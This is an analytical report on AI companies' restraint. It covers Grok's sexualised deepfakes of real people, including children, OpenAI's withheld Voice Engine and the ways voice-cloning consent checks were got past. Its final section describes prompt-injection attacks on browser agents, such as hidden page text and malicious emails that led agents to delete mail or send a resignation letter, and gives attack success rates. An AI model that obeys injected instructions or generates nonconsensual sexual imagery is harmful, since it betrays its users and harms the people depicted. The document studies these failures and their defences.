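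The true share may be higher. According to Euronews, analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI-generated, or if its maker left information about how it was made. As generators improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, so more synthetic images will pass for photographs. Children are also reporting more suspected fakes. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the material in 268 of the 420 met the legal definition of child sexual abuse imagery.

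These figures cannot show what share of the abuse comes from open-weight tools and what share from mainstream services, because the IWF's tests for synthetic images seldom identify the program that made them, and the Oxford researchers counted programs without seeing their output. But the evidence about children points towards open-weight tools. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes offenders who use powerful hardware and methods that can take months to learn, and reports that several open-source video generators released in 2025 immediately became popular with them. It also found companion chatbot sites that generated criminal images and advertised on mainstream social media. One mainstream service became a very large source of sexualised pictures of adults within a few days.

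### Grok floods X

That service was Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people. Anyone could ask Grok's account to edit a picture so that the person in it appeared in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok posted the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

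Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts were probably sexualised images of women, which amounts to 1.8 million images, or about 140 a minute.

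The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, reached a higher figure. In a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, it classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

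Both estimates depend on what counts as sexualised. The campaign group included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its 3 million must contain many pictures that would be legal to publish. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the sample covered a broader category. Even the lower estimate, which covers only women, is very large. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than an altered photograph, so the comparison understates the forum's output, but definitions alone cannot explain such a wide gap.

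xAI withdrew the feature in stages. On 8 January X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later it said that nobody could use the account to show real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and its separate app and website went on making sexual images in private. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, while guides to evading the restrictions circulated openly.

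In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Like Stability AI's licence, the lawsuit treats misuse as the user's responsibility. But xAI ran Grok on its own servers and could have blocked the requests, which Stability AI could not do once people had downloaded its model. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

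### Did the other companies' restraint matter?

Anyone who wanted a fake sexual picture in December 2025 could already get one. Stable Diffusion had been free for more than three years, and some websites would digitally undress people in photographs. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but users had already downloaded such models almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Still, people asked for millions of pictures within days of a large company making the process free, easy and public through Grok's new feature, which suggests that availability was not all that mattered.

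This is good evidence that the filters of other mainstream services had been limiting the harm. Most of Grok's users seem to have been casual misusers who would type a short request under someone's photograph but would not install software or search for a specialist website. The fall in output after X began charging also supports this, since even a small obstacle put many people off. Some of them probably moved to Grok's private app, in which case total output fell by less than the public count, but nobody has measured how many moved.

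Grok posted its sexual deepfakes on a social network, where friends and colleagues of the people depicted might see them. A rival that only generated such images in private would have done less damage, because a privately made image may never reach the person it depicts.

The filters did much less to stop determined offenders after August 2022. These offenders could use Stable Diffusion and its successors without supervision, and the IWF's figures suggest that they did. Restraint by the big companies therefore protected people mainly from the many casual misusers, and only while every big company took part. A single company ended that protection, and it had something to gain. X's head of product said that a four-day surge of traffic in early January had brought the highest engagement in X's history, though he did not mention the images.

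### Careful practice as a legal standard

The European Union came closest to requiring all companies to do what the careful ones already did. The European Parliament proposed banning AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have effective safety measures. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the text agreed in May covers systems built for this purpose and those sold "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

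A company that lets people undress strangers in images will find it hard to call its precautions reasonable when its competitors have blocked such requests for years. The rule does not define "reasonable" by what competitors do, but their filters show that blocking these requests is technically and commercially possible. Plaintiffs have begun to make this argument. Vergnolle quotes an American complaint that accuses xAI of failing to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

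The American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but by then sexual deepfakes had already spread widely on X. The Act sets no standard for image generators themselves, so developers don't violate it by leaving out filters and get no credit under it for including good ones.

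Regulators have been slow to apply existing laws. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it was still gathering evidence in October, after narrowing the case to X's duties on illegal content. Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster and found in June that Grok had broken privacy law (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*).

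The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. X had filed three annual assessments without mentioning Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban as much as it needed to enforce this older law. The Commission had not decided the case when the ban took effect, eleven months after Grok's images spread across X.

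## Voice cloning after OpenAI held back Voice Engine

OpenAI was ahead of most competitors with GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 but late with voice cloning. On 29 March 2024 it announced Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and said it would not release the model widely for the time being. By then several start-ups were selling voice cloning, one of which had done so for 14 months, and anyone could download free models that did much the same.

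OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and style. To copy a voice from a sample, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles how that person would read the text. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) adds that the model needs no further training for each speaker, so copying another voice takes almost no effort.

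OpenAI had built the model in late 2022 and had used it in products since September 2023, when ChatGPT gained a voice mode. In November 2023 it let other developers use six preset voices, which it had made from 15-second recordings of professional actors. In 2024, OpenAI therefore withheld only the ability for customers to choose whose voice to copy.

### The preview and its conditions

OpenAI had originally planned to admit as many as 100 developers through an application process, but The Japan Times (2024) reported that it cut the number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists. TechCrunch later reported that OpenAI had planned to launch on 7 March and had already set prices. According to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which repeats that report, the 100 developers would have had to show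 a social benefit or a responsible use. In March 2024, OpenAI was thus choosing between a small group of vetted customers and a larger one, not deciding whether to give voice cloning to everyone who used ChatGPT.

The partners included a maker of children's learning software, a company that translates videos while keeping the speaker's voice, and an app for people who cannot speak. Doctors at a neuroscience institute in Rhode Island used a recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

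OpenAI prohibited partners from impersonating anyone without consent or legal right, and required explicit, informed consent from the original speaker. Partners had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated, and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked all the audio with a hidden signal that identifies its source, and monitored how partners used the model. It said that any wide release of voice cloning, by anyone, should include a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

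In its announcement, OpenAI also recommended that banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity and that governments explore ways to protect people's voices. It wanted the public to learn what AI can fake and developers to work faster on ways to trace where a recording came from.

### Meta and Microsoft also hold back

Two larger companies made similar decisions about research models. In June 2023 Meta presented Voicebox, which could match the style of a two-second sample and read aloud in six languages. *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) says Meta did not publish the model or its code because of the potential for misuse. Meta did publish a paper on the method, along with details of a classifier that distinguished Voicebox's output from real speech.

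A year later Microsoft presented VALL-E 2, whose predecessor could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. *VALL-E 2* describes the system as the first of its kind to reach "human parity", meaning that its output scored better than genuine recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker in tests on two standard collections of recordings. Quality elsewhere depended on the length and clarity of the sample. Microsoft called VALL-E 2 purely a research project, said it had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public, and noted that someone might use it to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker.

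It is hard to say how much either company gave up. Microsoft sells custom and personal voices through its speech service, and its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* makes customers responsible for having the rights to what they publish. In July 2025 Meta bought PlayAI, a voice-cloning start-up with 35 employees (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices*). Publishing a method also makes it easier for others to build the model. In October 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere released F5-TTS, a downloadable voice-cloning model trained, like Voicebox, to fill in missing stretches of speech.

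### Rivals came first

| Date | Event | Who could clone a voice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | The programmer James Betker publishes Tortoise | Anyone with a suitable computer |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI builds Voice Engine | OpenAI staff |
| 23 January 2023 | ElevenLabs opens its beta | Anyone |
| June 2023 | Meta presents Voicebox | Meta staff |
| November 2023 | Coqui publishes XTTS version 2 | Anyone with a suitable computer |
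| 29 March 2024 | OpenAI announces Voice Engine | About 10 partners |
| June 2024 | Microsoft presents VALL-E 2 | Microsoft staff |
| August 2025 | Microsoft publishes VibeVoice | Anyone with a suitable computer |
| December 2025 | OpenAI widens access to its Custom Voices | Customers it approves |

ElevenLabs opened its service 431 days before OpenAI's announcement, so there was no head start counting from that date. Counting from late 2022, when OpenAI finished the model, the head start was a few weeks or months at most, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about it during that time. The head start may have been slightly longer for the most convincing fakes, if Voice Engine was better than the early competing products, but ElevenLabs' first version was already good enough to cause trouble.

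The start-up ElevenLabs launched a tool that let users copy a voice from small audio samples. Within a week, users of the message board 4chan seem to have used it to make the podcaster Joe Rogan, the commentator Ben Shapiro and the actor Emma Watson say racist and other offensive things, as Vice reported. The company acknowledged an "increasing number" of misuse cases. On 1 February, nine days after the launch, it announced that free users could no longer create custom voices and that it would ban accounts reported for harmful content and release a tool to detect AI-generated audio, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

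ElevenLabs added its first safeguards because of an embarrassing incident, more than a year before OpenAI published its recommendations. Charging for custom voices probably deterred many pranksters, much as requiring payment later reduced the number of images from Grok, but it would hardly have deterred a fraudster who expected to steal thousands of dollars.

Open-weight models made such limits easier to avoid. Coqui's XTTS could copy a voice from a six-second clip, and in January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen3-TTS, which needed three seconds. Microsoft, which had withheld VALL-E 2 because of the risk of misuse, released an open voice model 14 months later and then tried to withdraw it. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company published the model, which could generate 90 minutes of conversation, on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September because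 people had used it in ways inconsistent with its purpose. Outside programmers had put up a backup copy the day before Microsoft announced the removal. When Microsoft published a smaller model in December, it restricted the voices users could give it. A copy of the release notes kept by the programmer ivanrdg (2025), in *VibeVoice*, gives deepfakes as one reason.

### Consumer Reports tests six products

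In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of whether six voice-cloning products would confirm that a speaker had agreed to have their voice cloned. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, as someone might with a recording from social media.

| Product | Check before cloning | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A tick box or similar declaration | Ticking the box |
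| Speechify | A tick box or similar declaration | Ticking the box |
| PlayHT | A tick box or similar declaration | Ticking the box |
| Lovo | A tick box or similar declaration | Ticking the box |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Playing existing audio from a computer |
| Descript | A recording of a set consent statement | A clone of the voice made with another service |

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that the first four companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and that products with so few safeguards may violate existing consumer law. NBC Miami describes only Descript's check as somewhat effective. But Descript, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, asked new customers for only a name and an email address, according to Claburn's coverage of the test in The Register.

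The test is good evidence of how easily a stranger could copy a voice, but it did not measure how often people abused these products. It also covered only six popular services, any of which may have changed its checks since. Still, a year after OpenAI recommended verifying consent, four of the six relied on the customer's word. By then, ElevenLabs had had two years to learn from its own experience.

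Resemble AI's and Descript's checks failed for different reasons. Resemble AI could have made its check harder to fool by asking for an unpredictable sentence. Descript's problem was mostly outside its control, because a fraudster can use a clone made elsewhere to produce any consent statement. But someone who already has a convincing clone has little reason to make a second one, so this flaw matters less than it seems. The statement still stops people who have only an old recording, the group a consent check most needs to stop.

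### What OpenAI offers now

In May 2025, OpenAI was still testing Voice Engine in a small preview with a short list of partners. On 22 December 2025 it announced "broader access" to what it now called Custom Voices, though Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, says it still limited them to eligible customers to keep the technology safe. This wider offer came almost 21 months after the March 2024 announcement. By then, OpenAI had had the model for about three years.

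In autumn 2026, OpenAI still has strict terms for copying real voices. Customers must ask its sales team for access, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices. OpenAI requires two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence consenting to have a synthetic voice created. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds, which the system rejects if the speaker does not match the first recording. These checks are close to what Consumer Reports wanted from the whole industry, although Descript's experience suggests that someone could use a voice cloned with another company's tool to read the consent sentence.

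OpenAI also lets all its developer customers generate a new voice from a description, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a medium pitch. This requires no recording, so there is nobody to ask for consent. OpenAI's *Service Terms* forbid customers to use the feature to reproduce anyone's voice without permission and require them to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. A careful description might produce a rough likeness of someone, but this is a poor way to impersonate a specific person, such as a son calling his mother. OpenAI can therefore sell original voices widely while restricting the feature most useful for impersonation.

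### Where customers went

ElevenLabs attracted more than one million users within five months of its launch, according to AlgeriaTech's *The $500 Million Bet on Enterprise Voice*. It took 20 months to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts), so most of its growth came after OpenAI's announcement. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue* reports that the figure was $350 million at the end of 2025 and more than $500 million by May 2026. By November it was $700 million, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* that investors were discussing valuing the company at three times its February valuation.

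This growth shows that customers had alternatives, but not how many would have chosen OpenAI if it had released Voice Engine. ElevenLabs also sells music, ready-made voices and automated agents that talk to a company's customers. ElevenLabs (2026) attributes 55% of its revenue to businesses and much of its growth to those agents. Most of this revenue probably doesn't come from imitating people without their consent. OpenAI also sold preset voices throughout the period and competed for much of the same business.

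If OpenAI had released Voice Engine widely, its price might have drawn some customers away from competitors. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* gives a planned price of about $1 per hour of speech, and an ElevenLabs price of $11 a month for 100,000 characters. An hour of speech is roughly 50,000 characters, so the ElevenLabs price works out to about $5.50 per hour. A wide release at OpenAI's price would have pressured ElevenLabs and others to charge less. Lower prices would have helped publishers and disabled users, but also anyone planning thousands of fraudulent calls.

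### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known misuse of a cloned voice happened two months before OpenAI's announcement. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it. The man he hired to make the recording said he had used ElevenLabs, spent about a dollar, and finished in under 20 minutes. ElevenLabs suspended the account used to make it.

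In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, an offence that does not require a cloned voice. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. ElevenLabs paid no penalty. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. Kramer maintained that he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

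The call also shows how little OpenAI could have prevented by holding back. Someone with no special resources had already imitated the president's voice for a few dollars. Keeping Voice Engine from a hundred developers in March left that option available, and might only have given the next imitator one fewer supplier to choose from.

### What the fraud figures can show

Criminals use cloned voices. By early 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, was warning in a post quoted by Recorded Future (2023) that fraudsters could use them for impostor scams and extortion. In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone was sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials. How much money people lose this way is much less clear.

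The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Its categories describe the type of crime, such as investment fraud or extortion, not the tools used. A call from someone pretending to be the victim's grandson falls in the same category whether or not the voice was cloned, and the victim may not know whether it was.

The FTC's figures allow a rough test of whether cheap voice cloning made impostors much more successful. Americans reported losing about $2.6 billion to impostors in 2022, the last year before ElevenLabs opened, and $2.95 billion in 2024, an increase of 13%. Over the same two years, reported losses to all kinds of fraud rose 42%, from $8.8 billion to $12.5 billion. If cloning had helped impostors that much, their share of total losses would probably have grown, but it shrank.

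This is some evidence against the most alarming accounts, though far from proof that the harm is small. Most victims never report a fraud, and criminals also use cloned celebrity voices in advertisements for fake investments, which the FTC counts in a different category. BGR mentions reports that AI voice cloning was the third fastest-growing scam of 2024. That may be true, but a scam can grow fast from a small base, so the ranking doesn't show its size. None of these figures is broken down by the company whose software made the voice, so they cannot show how much harm a release by OpenAI would have added.

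### Banks, watermarks and the law

OpenAI's warning might have prompted defenders to act even if it gave them no head start. Its advice that banks stop using voices as passwords is the easiest part to check. In early 2023, a journalist broke into his own bank account with an ElevenLabs clone of his voice, and that May the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee wrote to several large American banks about the problem. Banks therefore had public evidence of the weakness a year before OpenAI's advice.

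Some banks kept using voice checks. In November 2024 a BBC reporter used a clone of her own voice to pass the checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voice as authorisation to move large sums, which he called crazy. If any banks did drop voice checks, their own fraud losses and the earlier demonstrations gave them at least as much reason as OpenAI's blog post. Continued use of voice checks does not always mean that a clone alone would open an account, because the bank may also ask for a password or a code.

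Detection has improved unevenly. According to Sacra, ElevenLabs has launched a product that analyses live audio to judge whether a caller is a person or a machine, and expects government agencies to be among its users. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2025 that unaided listeners took a cloned voice for the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and recognised AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time.

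A watermark works only if the supplier adds it and nobody removes it. OpenAI's watermark could identify recordings made by its own partners, who had already agreed to disclose them. It does not help identify a voice from an open-weight model whose user has left the watermark out. A careful company's restraint therefore does less to help trace fakes than requiring every supplier to add a watermark would.

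The law changed quickly in early 2024, though mostly before OpenAI spoke.

- On 8 February the FCC ruled that the 1991 law on artificial voices in telephone calls covers AI-generated ones, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. This followed the fake Biden call, although the FCC had begun studying the issue the previous November.
- A week later the FTC proposed extending its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have covered companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, customers will use for illegal impersonation. The agency had already opened a competition for ways to detect or prevent harmful cloning.
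- On 21 March Tennessee became the first state to protect people's voices explicitly against AI imitation. Its law, which the music industry had sought, also allows lawsuits against suppliers of tools whose main purpose is unauthorised copying.

California followed in September with two laws on digital copies of performers, one covering performers who have died. The 2023 actors' strike, in which digital copies were a major issue, is a more likely cause of these laws than Voice Engine.

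OpenAI may have had some influence before its announcement. It says that, starting in summer 2023, it showed the model to "global policymakers at the highest levels" and discussed the risks with them. Such a demonstration could well have conveyed the danger more vividly than a written report. But by then anyone could try ElevenLabs' product, and no law or rule is publicly known to have resulted from OpenAI's briefings.

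OpenAI's restraint seems to have had equally little effect on other suppliers. CereProc, which has worked on synthetic speech for more than twenty years, responded to the announcement with an article, *Navigating the Future of Synthetic Speech*, on how its own practice fitted OpenAI's four recommendations. That shows some interest in appearing responsible. The Consumer Reports test a year later is better evidence of how the industry behaved, and most of the companies it examined had not adopted the central safeguard.

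### Would a wider release have done more good?

BGR argues that OpenAI was right to wait because wide access would have made cloning even easier for malicious users. Its main evidence is the number of deepfakes ordinary people made with ChatGPT's image generator after its release in 2025, which showed that many people will misuse a tool once it is easy to reach. The large number of sexual images made with Grok supports the same point. A voice-cloning button in ChatGPT could have led many people to fake the voice of a classmate or an ex-partner, including people who would never have opened an ElevenLabs account.

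That argument is strong against a cloning feature with weak checks, but OpenAI was not planning one in March 2024. Giving access to a hundred selected developers, all required to obtain the speaker's consent, would probably have caused very little additional misuse. The main benefit of restraint is that OpenAI did not later add unrestricted cloning to a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is impossible to estimate with confidence how many fakes this prevented, because nobody knows what safeguards the product would have had.

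Releasing a careful product early to take customers from careless suppliers, as the opposing view recommends, would have prevented little fraud. The customers most likely to switch to OpenAI were businesses that already had permission to use the voices and were not committing fraud. Fraudsters, whose uses have the high harm rate in the displacement calculation, would have stayed with suppliers that only required them to tick a box. An early release would still have given more patients and translators access to a good tool, and its low price might have won over a large part of the market.

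A careful product could still help indirectly by showing competitors that customers will accept a consent check. Descript's product already did this, but four of its rivals had not copied the check by March 2025. ElevenLabs, one of the four, had $350 million in recurring revenue by the end of that year. OpenAI is much larger than Descript, and if it had sold voice cloning with consent checks at a sixth of the price, business customers might have begun to demand the same checks from everyone. ElevenLabs might also have competed by making cloning even easier.

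The case for releasing voice cloning early therefore depends more on its good uses than on any reduction in fraud. People who wanted to read audiobooks in their own voice, or to speak again after an illness, could often buy something similar elsewhere, so OpenAI's caution harmed them less than it would have if nobody else had offered cloning. For the same reason, it did very little to protect people whose voices strangers wanted to copy.

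## Browser agents and prompt injection, 2024 to 2026

Unlike voice cloning, which is dangerous mostly because of what its users intend, browser agents mainly endanger their own users. A browser agent is an AI system that reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites on a user's behalf, for example to book a table or draft replies to email. It often works in a browser where the user is already logged in to an email account, a bank or an employer's systems.

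A prompt injection attack places instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, a security researcher hid an instruction in faint grey text in a Google document, for any AI analysing the page to say "Trust No AI". When the researcher asked ChatGPT for a summary, it replied with those words instead. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that The Register got the same result in its own test.

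That prank did no damage, but an agent that can send email or make payments might follow a harmful instruction in the same way. A language model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" (Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

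Prompt injection is an accident risk for the agent's user. Someone who plants instructions on a web page needs other people to use an agent, whereas the wrongdoer in the earlier cases needed access to the product, such as a fraudster using a voice-cloning tool.

### Anthropic goes first

Anthropic released the first version of "computer use" on 22 October 2024. Its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at screenshots and calculated how many pixels to move the cursor before clicking. It was slow and made many mistakes. On OSWorld, a standard test of computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, compared with 7.7% for the next-best AI model and 70–75% for people. Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that only software developers could easily use it, because they had to supply the computer Claude would control.

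Anthropic warned of prompt injection when it launched computer use. In *Developing a computer use model*, it said it went ahead because later models might pose catastrophic risks, and it thought it better to introduce the skill while its models still needed only ordinary safeguards. That way, it could start dealing with safety problems "before the stakes are too high". It left most of the precautions to developers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), it advised them to run Claude on an isolated virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and websites, and have a person oversee sensitive actions.

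OpenAI had been developing a similar agent, Operator, but had not released it. In January 2025 The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had caused the delay. According to Landymore's *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, some OpenAI employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same (The Decoder, *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week*, 2024).

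These critics worked for a competitor whose own product was late. Zaremba may still have been right that people would have judged OpenAI more harshly. If so, a market leader has a stronger reason to wait than a smaller company does. It is unclear how long OpenAI waited. Bloomberg had reported in mid-November that the company planned a January launch, so OpenAI had probably already allowed for most of the delay.

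### Operator's safeguards

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, 93 days after Anthropic released computer use, to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Operator ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers, so it did not automatically have access to everything on the user's computer. It often asked for confirmation, and the user could take control to enter card details. A second model monitored the screen and paused the task if it detected suspicious content. OpenAI also used automated checks and human reviewers to find new attacks, and could update the monitor within hours to detect them.

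OpenAI reported that Operator recognised all but one of the prompt injections in an early internal test. That is weak evidence of how it would perform against outsiders with more time and different ideas. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, was sceptical and expected new kinds of attack once the public could try the agent. He recommended starting a new session for each task so that it would not still be logged in to accounts from earlier ones. OpenAI also predicted new attacks in Operator's system card, its published account of the model's risks and tests, and noted that many of the defences themselves relied on machine learning.

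Within a month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to get information out of Operator without triggering its request for confirmation (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT Operator*). The delay therefore produced an agent that was still vulnerable to prompt injection, though it had several protections that Anthropic had left developers to arrange for themselves.

### The cautious company becomes the early one

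Google first offered its browser agent, Project Mariner, only to testers. In August 2025 Anthropic was similarly careful with Claude for Chrome, an extension that let Claude act in a user's own browser. It began with 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan, according to *Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls*.

By then, Perplexity, an AI search company, had a browser, Comet, with a built-in agent. That August, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that a hidden instruction in a public Reddit post could make Comet carry out malicious commands. Anthropic's pilot therefore gave it time to improve its own product, but no head start over the whole market.

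| Date | Event | Who could use the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic releases computer use | Developers, on computers they supplied |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator | Subscribers paying $200 a month |
| August 2025 | Anthropic starts the Claude for Chrome pilot | 1,000 Max subscribers |
| October 2025 | OpenAI launches Atlas | Paying subscribers |
| November 2025 | Anthropic moves Claude for Chrome to beta | All Max subscribers |
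| 2026 | Anthropic makes it generally available as Claude in Chrome | Subscribers to any paid plan |

OpenAI launched Atlas nine months after Operator. The company said the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or use saved passwords, and would not log in to any account without the user's specific approval. But its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". OpenAI had reportedly delayed Operator because of prompt injection, yet it released a more capable agent before solving the problem. Anthropic, which OpenAI's staff had criticised for launching too early, was still limiting its browser agent to a small group.

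Two days after the launch, Brave reported that AI browsers as a category were highly vulnerable. Brave had a commercial interest in saying so, but OpenAI had already conceded much of this. Predicting a company's next decision from its reputation is risky, because the same company may release one capability and withhold another. OpenAI withheld Voice Engine from customers throughout this period, and Anthropic, the first to release computer use, later kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public.

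### Anthropic's attack tests

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude against 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that 23.6% succeeded when Claude worked autonomously and without safeguards. In one test, Claude followed a fake security message and deleted a user's email without asking. New safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%, and from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of attacks that exploited browser features.

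These safeguards included permissions for individual websites, confirmations for purchases and publishing, and classifiers, which are small models trained to recognise attacks. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that Anthropic also blocked some categories of website, including financial services and pirated content. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be wise to release such an agent without complete protection. Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode it had tested.

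In November 2025 Anthropic tested its safeguards again with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the success rate of the attacks that reached the model.

| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
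| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The August safeguards halved the attack success rate in the August test, but against this attacker they reduced it by only about a fifth for the two Sonnet models and by less than a tenth for the others. The November safeguards worked much better. They also mattered more than the choice of model, since the older Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards was harder to hijack than Opus 4.5 with the old ones. This is good evidence that Anthropic used the three months of limited access well.

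Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk. If each attack independently has a 1.4% chance of working, an agent that encounters 50 attacks has about a 51% chance of following at least one. Most users probably encounter far fewer attacks, but an agent that reads many pages has more chances to encounter them.

### OpenAI says the problem will last

On 22 December 2025 OpenAI described an AI attacker it had built to find weaknesses in Atlas. The attacker tries a prompt injection on a simulated copy of the browser agent, sees the agent's reasoning and actions, then revises the attack and tries again. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. Outside attackers cannot see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI hoped to find attacks before they did.

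In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks it had found and released that version to all Atlas users two months after Atlas launched.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) nevertheless concludes that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If that is right, a company that waits for a complete solution will probably never release an agent, and the case for a delay depends on how much protections improve during it. Judging by Anthropic's figures for August to November 2025, a few months can make a large difference, at least against known types of attack.

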